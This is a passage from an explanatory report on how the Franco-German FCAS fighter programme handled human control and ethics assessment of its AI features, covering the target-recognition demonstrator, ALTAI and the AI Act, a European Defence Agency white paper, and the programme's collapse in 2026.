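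Azzano and colleagues argued that autonomous weapons are hard to ban because nobody can define them unambiguously. The Franco-German compromise has a similar difficulty, since states would have to agree on what counts as "sufficient" control.

In a joint contribution, the FCAS Forum panel argued that a European system without a high level of automation would be militarily ineffective and so pointless, and that the task was therefore to design the system so that automated decisions remain human ones. The FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022) records that participants at a later meeting cited the Patriot air defence system, which had used automation for 30 years while people performed the critical functions. Human judgement is also fallible, since a pilot in fog or under stress is already working with probabilities.

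Realistic tests could settle part of this disagreement by showing whether operators notice the software's errors in time and are willing to overrule it. But people who think a machine should never select a human being as a target would still object, however good the test results or the engineering.

### What followed the white paper

In August 2021, Airbus hired Fraunhofer FKIE and the company DMI Solutions to develop the demonstrator with the help of former fighter pilots, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *Explainable AI* (2021). By October 2022 it could pick out armoured vehicles in aerial photographs, though the forum noted that camouflage can deceive this kind of software. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) show that its members were also considering IEEE 7000, a standard for addressing ethical concerns during design, but doubted that it fully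 suited FCAS. The minutes contain no error rates or results from tests with pilots. An ALTAI assessment covering the other five requirements is not readily available.

The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, so its duties on human oversight, accuracy and record-keeping would not bind a purely military FCAS. The law firm CMS says that international humanitarian law, export controls and the terms of defence contracts still apply. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development, does not support autonomous weapons that select and strike individuals without meaningful human control.

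Airbus nevertheless uses ALTAI and the AI Act to promote its defence products. Its *Enhancing Cyber Solutions with AI* and *Why we need AI within Defence* both describe the company's AI as aligned with them. Neither ALTAI nor the AI Act is binding on purely military systems, so customers would need to see the assessments themselves to know what this alignment means in practice.

In May 2025, the European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on defence, published *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, a white paper by a working group from industry, universities and defence ministries. Its survey of relevant activities includes a single paragraph on the FCAS paper, describing it as addressing human oversight, transparency and accountability. The FCAS paper discusses human oversight, but its ALTAI trial did not cover human oversight.

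This mention is not an independent endorsement, because Bruno Carron, one of the nine FCAS authors, also co-wrote the agency's paper, and another, Alexis De Cacqueray, contributed to it. Carron had presented the FCAS work at a French conference on defence and AI in June 2021, using almost the same slides as the forum's (Carron 2021, *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS*). Brunessaux is not among the agency paper's authors or contributors, or on the full list of working group members.

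The agency's work takes up two questions that the FCAS white paper left open. The agency's own white paper describes AI4DEF, an EU-funded project that includes a version of ALTAI specialised for defence. Its annex considers an armed drone and recommends that the operator always know who is in control and, if the connection fails, whether the drone is likely to continue its attack, choose a new target, hover or abort the mission. The annex calls for strict adherence to all seven of the expert group's requirements but does not test the drone against them.

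### The end of the joint fighter

Singsit (2026), in *Germany, France abandon $115bn new-generation fighter jet programme*, reported the end of the joint FCAS fighter on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Singsit (2026), in *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse*, described a new alliance of Airbus, seven other German companies and a group of Spanish ones. The existing FCAS contracts were due to end in 2026, and the companies wanted governments to keep paying for the work, according to Sprenger (2026), in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*. France has turned to an upgraded version of its Rafale fighter, accompanied by drones, as Newdick (2026) reported in *France Accelerates Rafale F5 Upgrade After Collapse Of FCAS Next-Gen Fighter Project*.

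Germany still wants a new fighter but has not chosen partners. A defence ministry paper reportedly recommended Sweden and Spain over Britain (Linnemann, *Schweden oder Briten*, 2026). A few days later, Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, said the company could join the British, Japanese and Italian fighter project (Euronews, *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse*, 2026). In late November, Wolf suggested in *Taurus Neo* (2026) that a joint missile purchase by Germany, Spain and Sweden might lead to cooperation on a combat aircraft.

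The digital part of FCAS might outlast the fighter project. CSDS's *After FCAS* (2026), a policy brief from a Brussels research centre, proposes that European countries build separate aircraft but share technologies such as engines and a digital cloud. Most of the uses of AI in the 2021 white paper, including target recognition and situational awareness, do not depend on a particular aircraft, so engineers on any successor project will face the same questions about human control.
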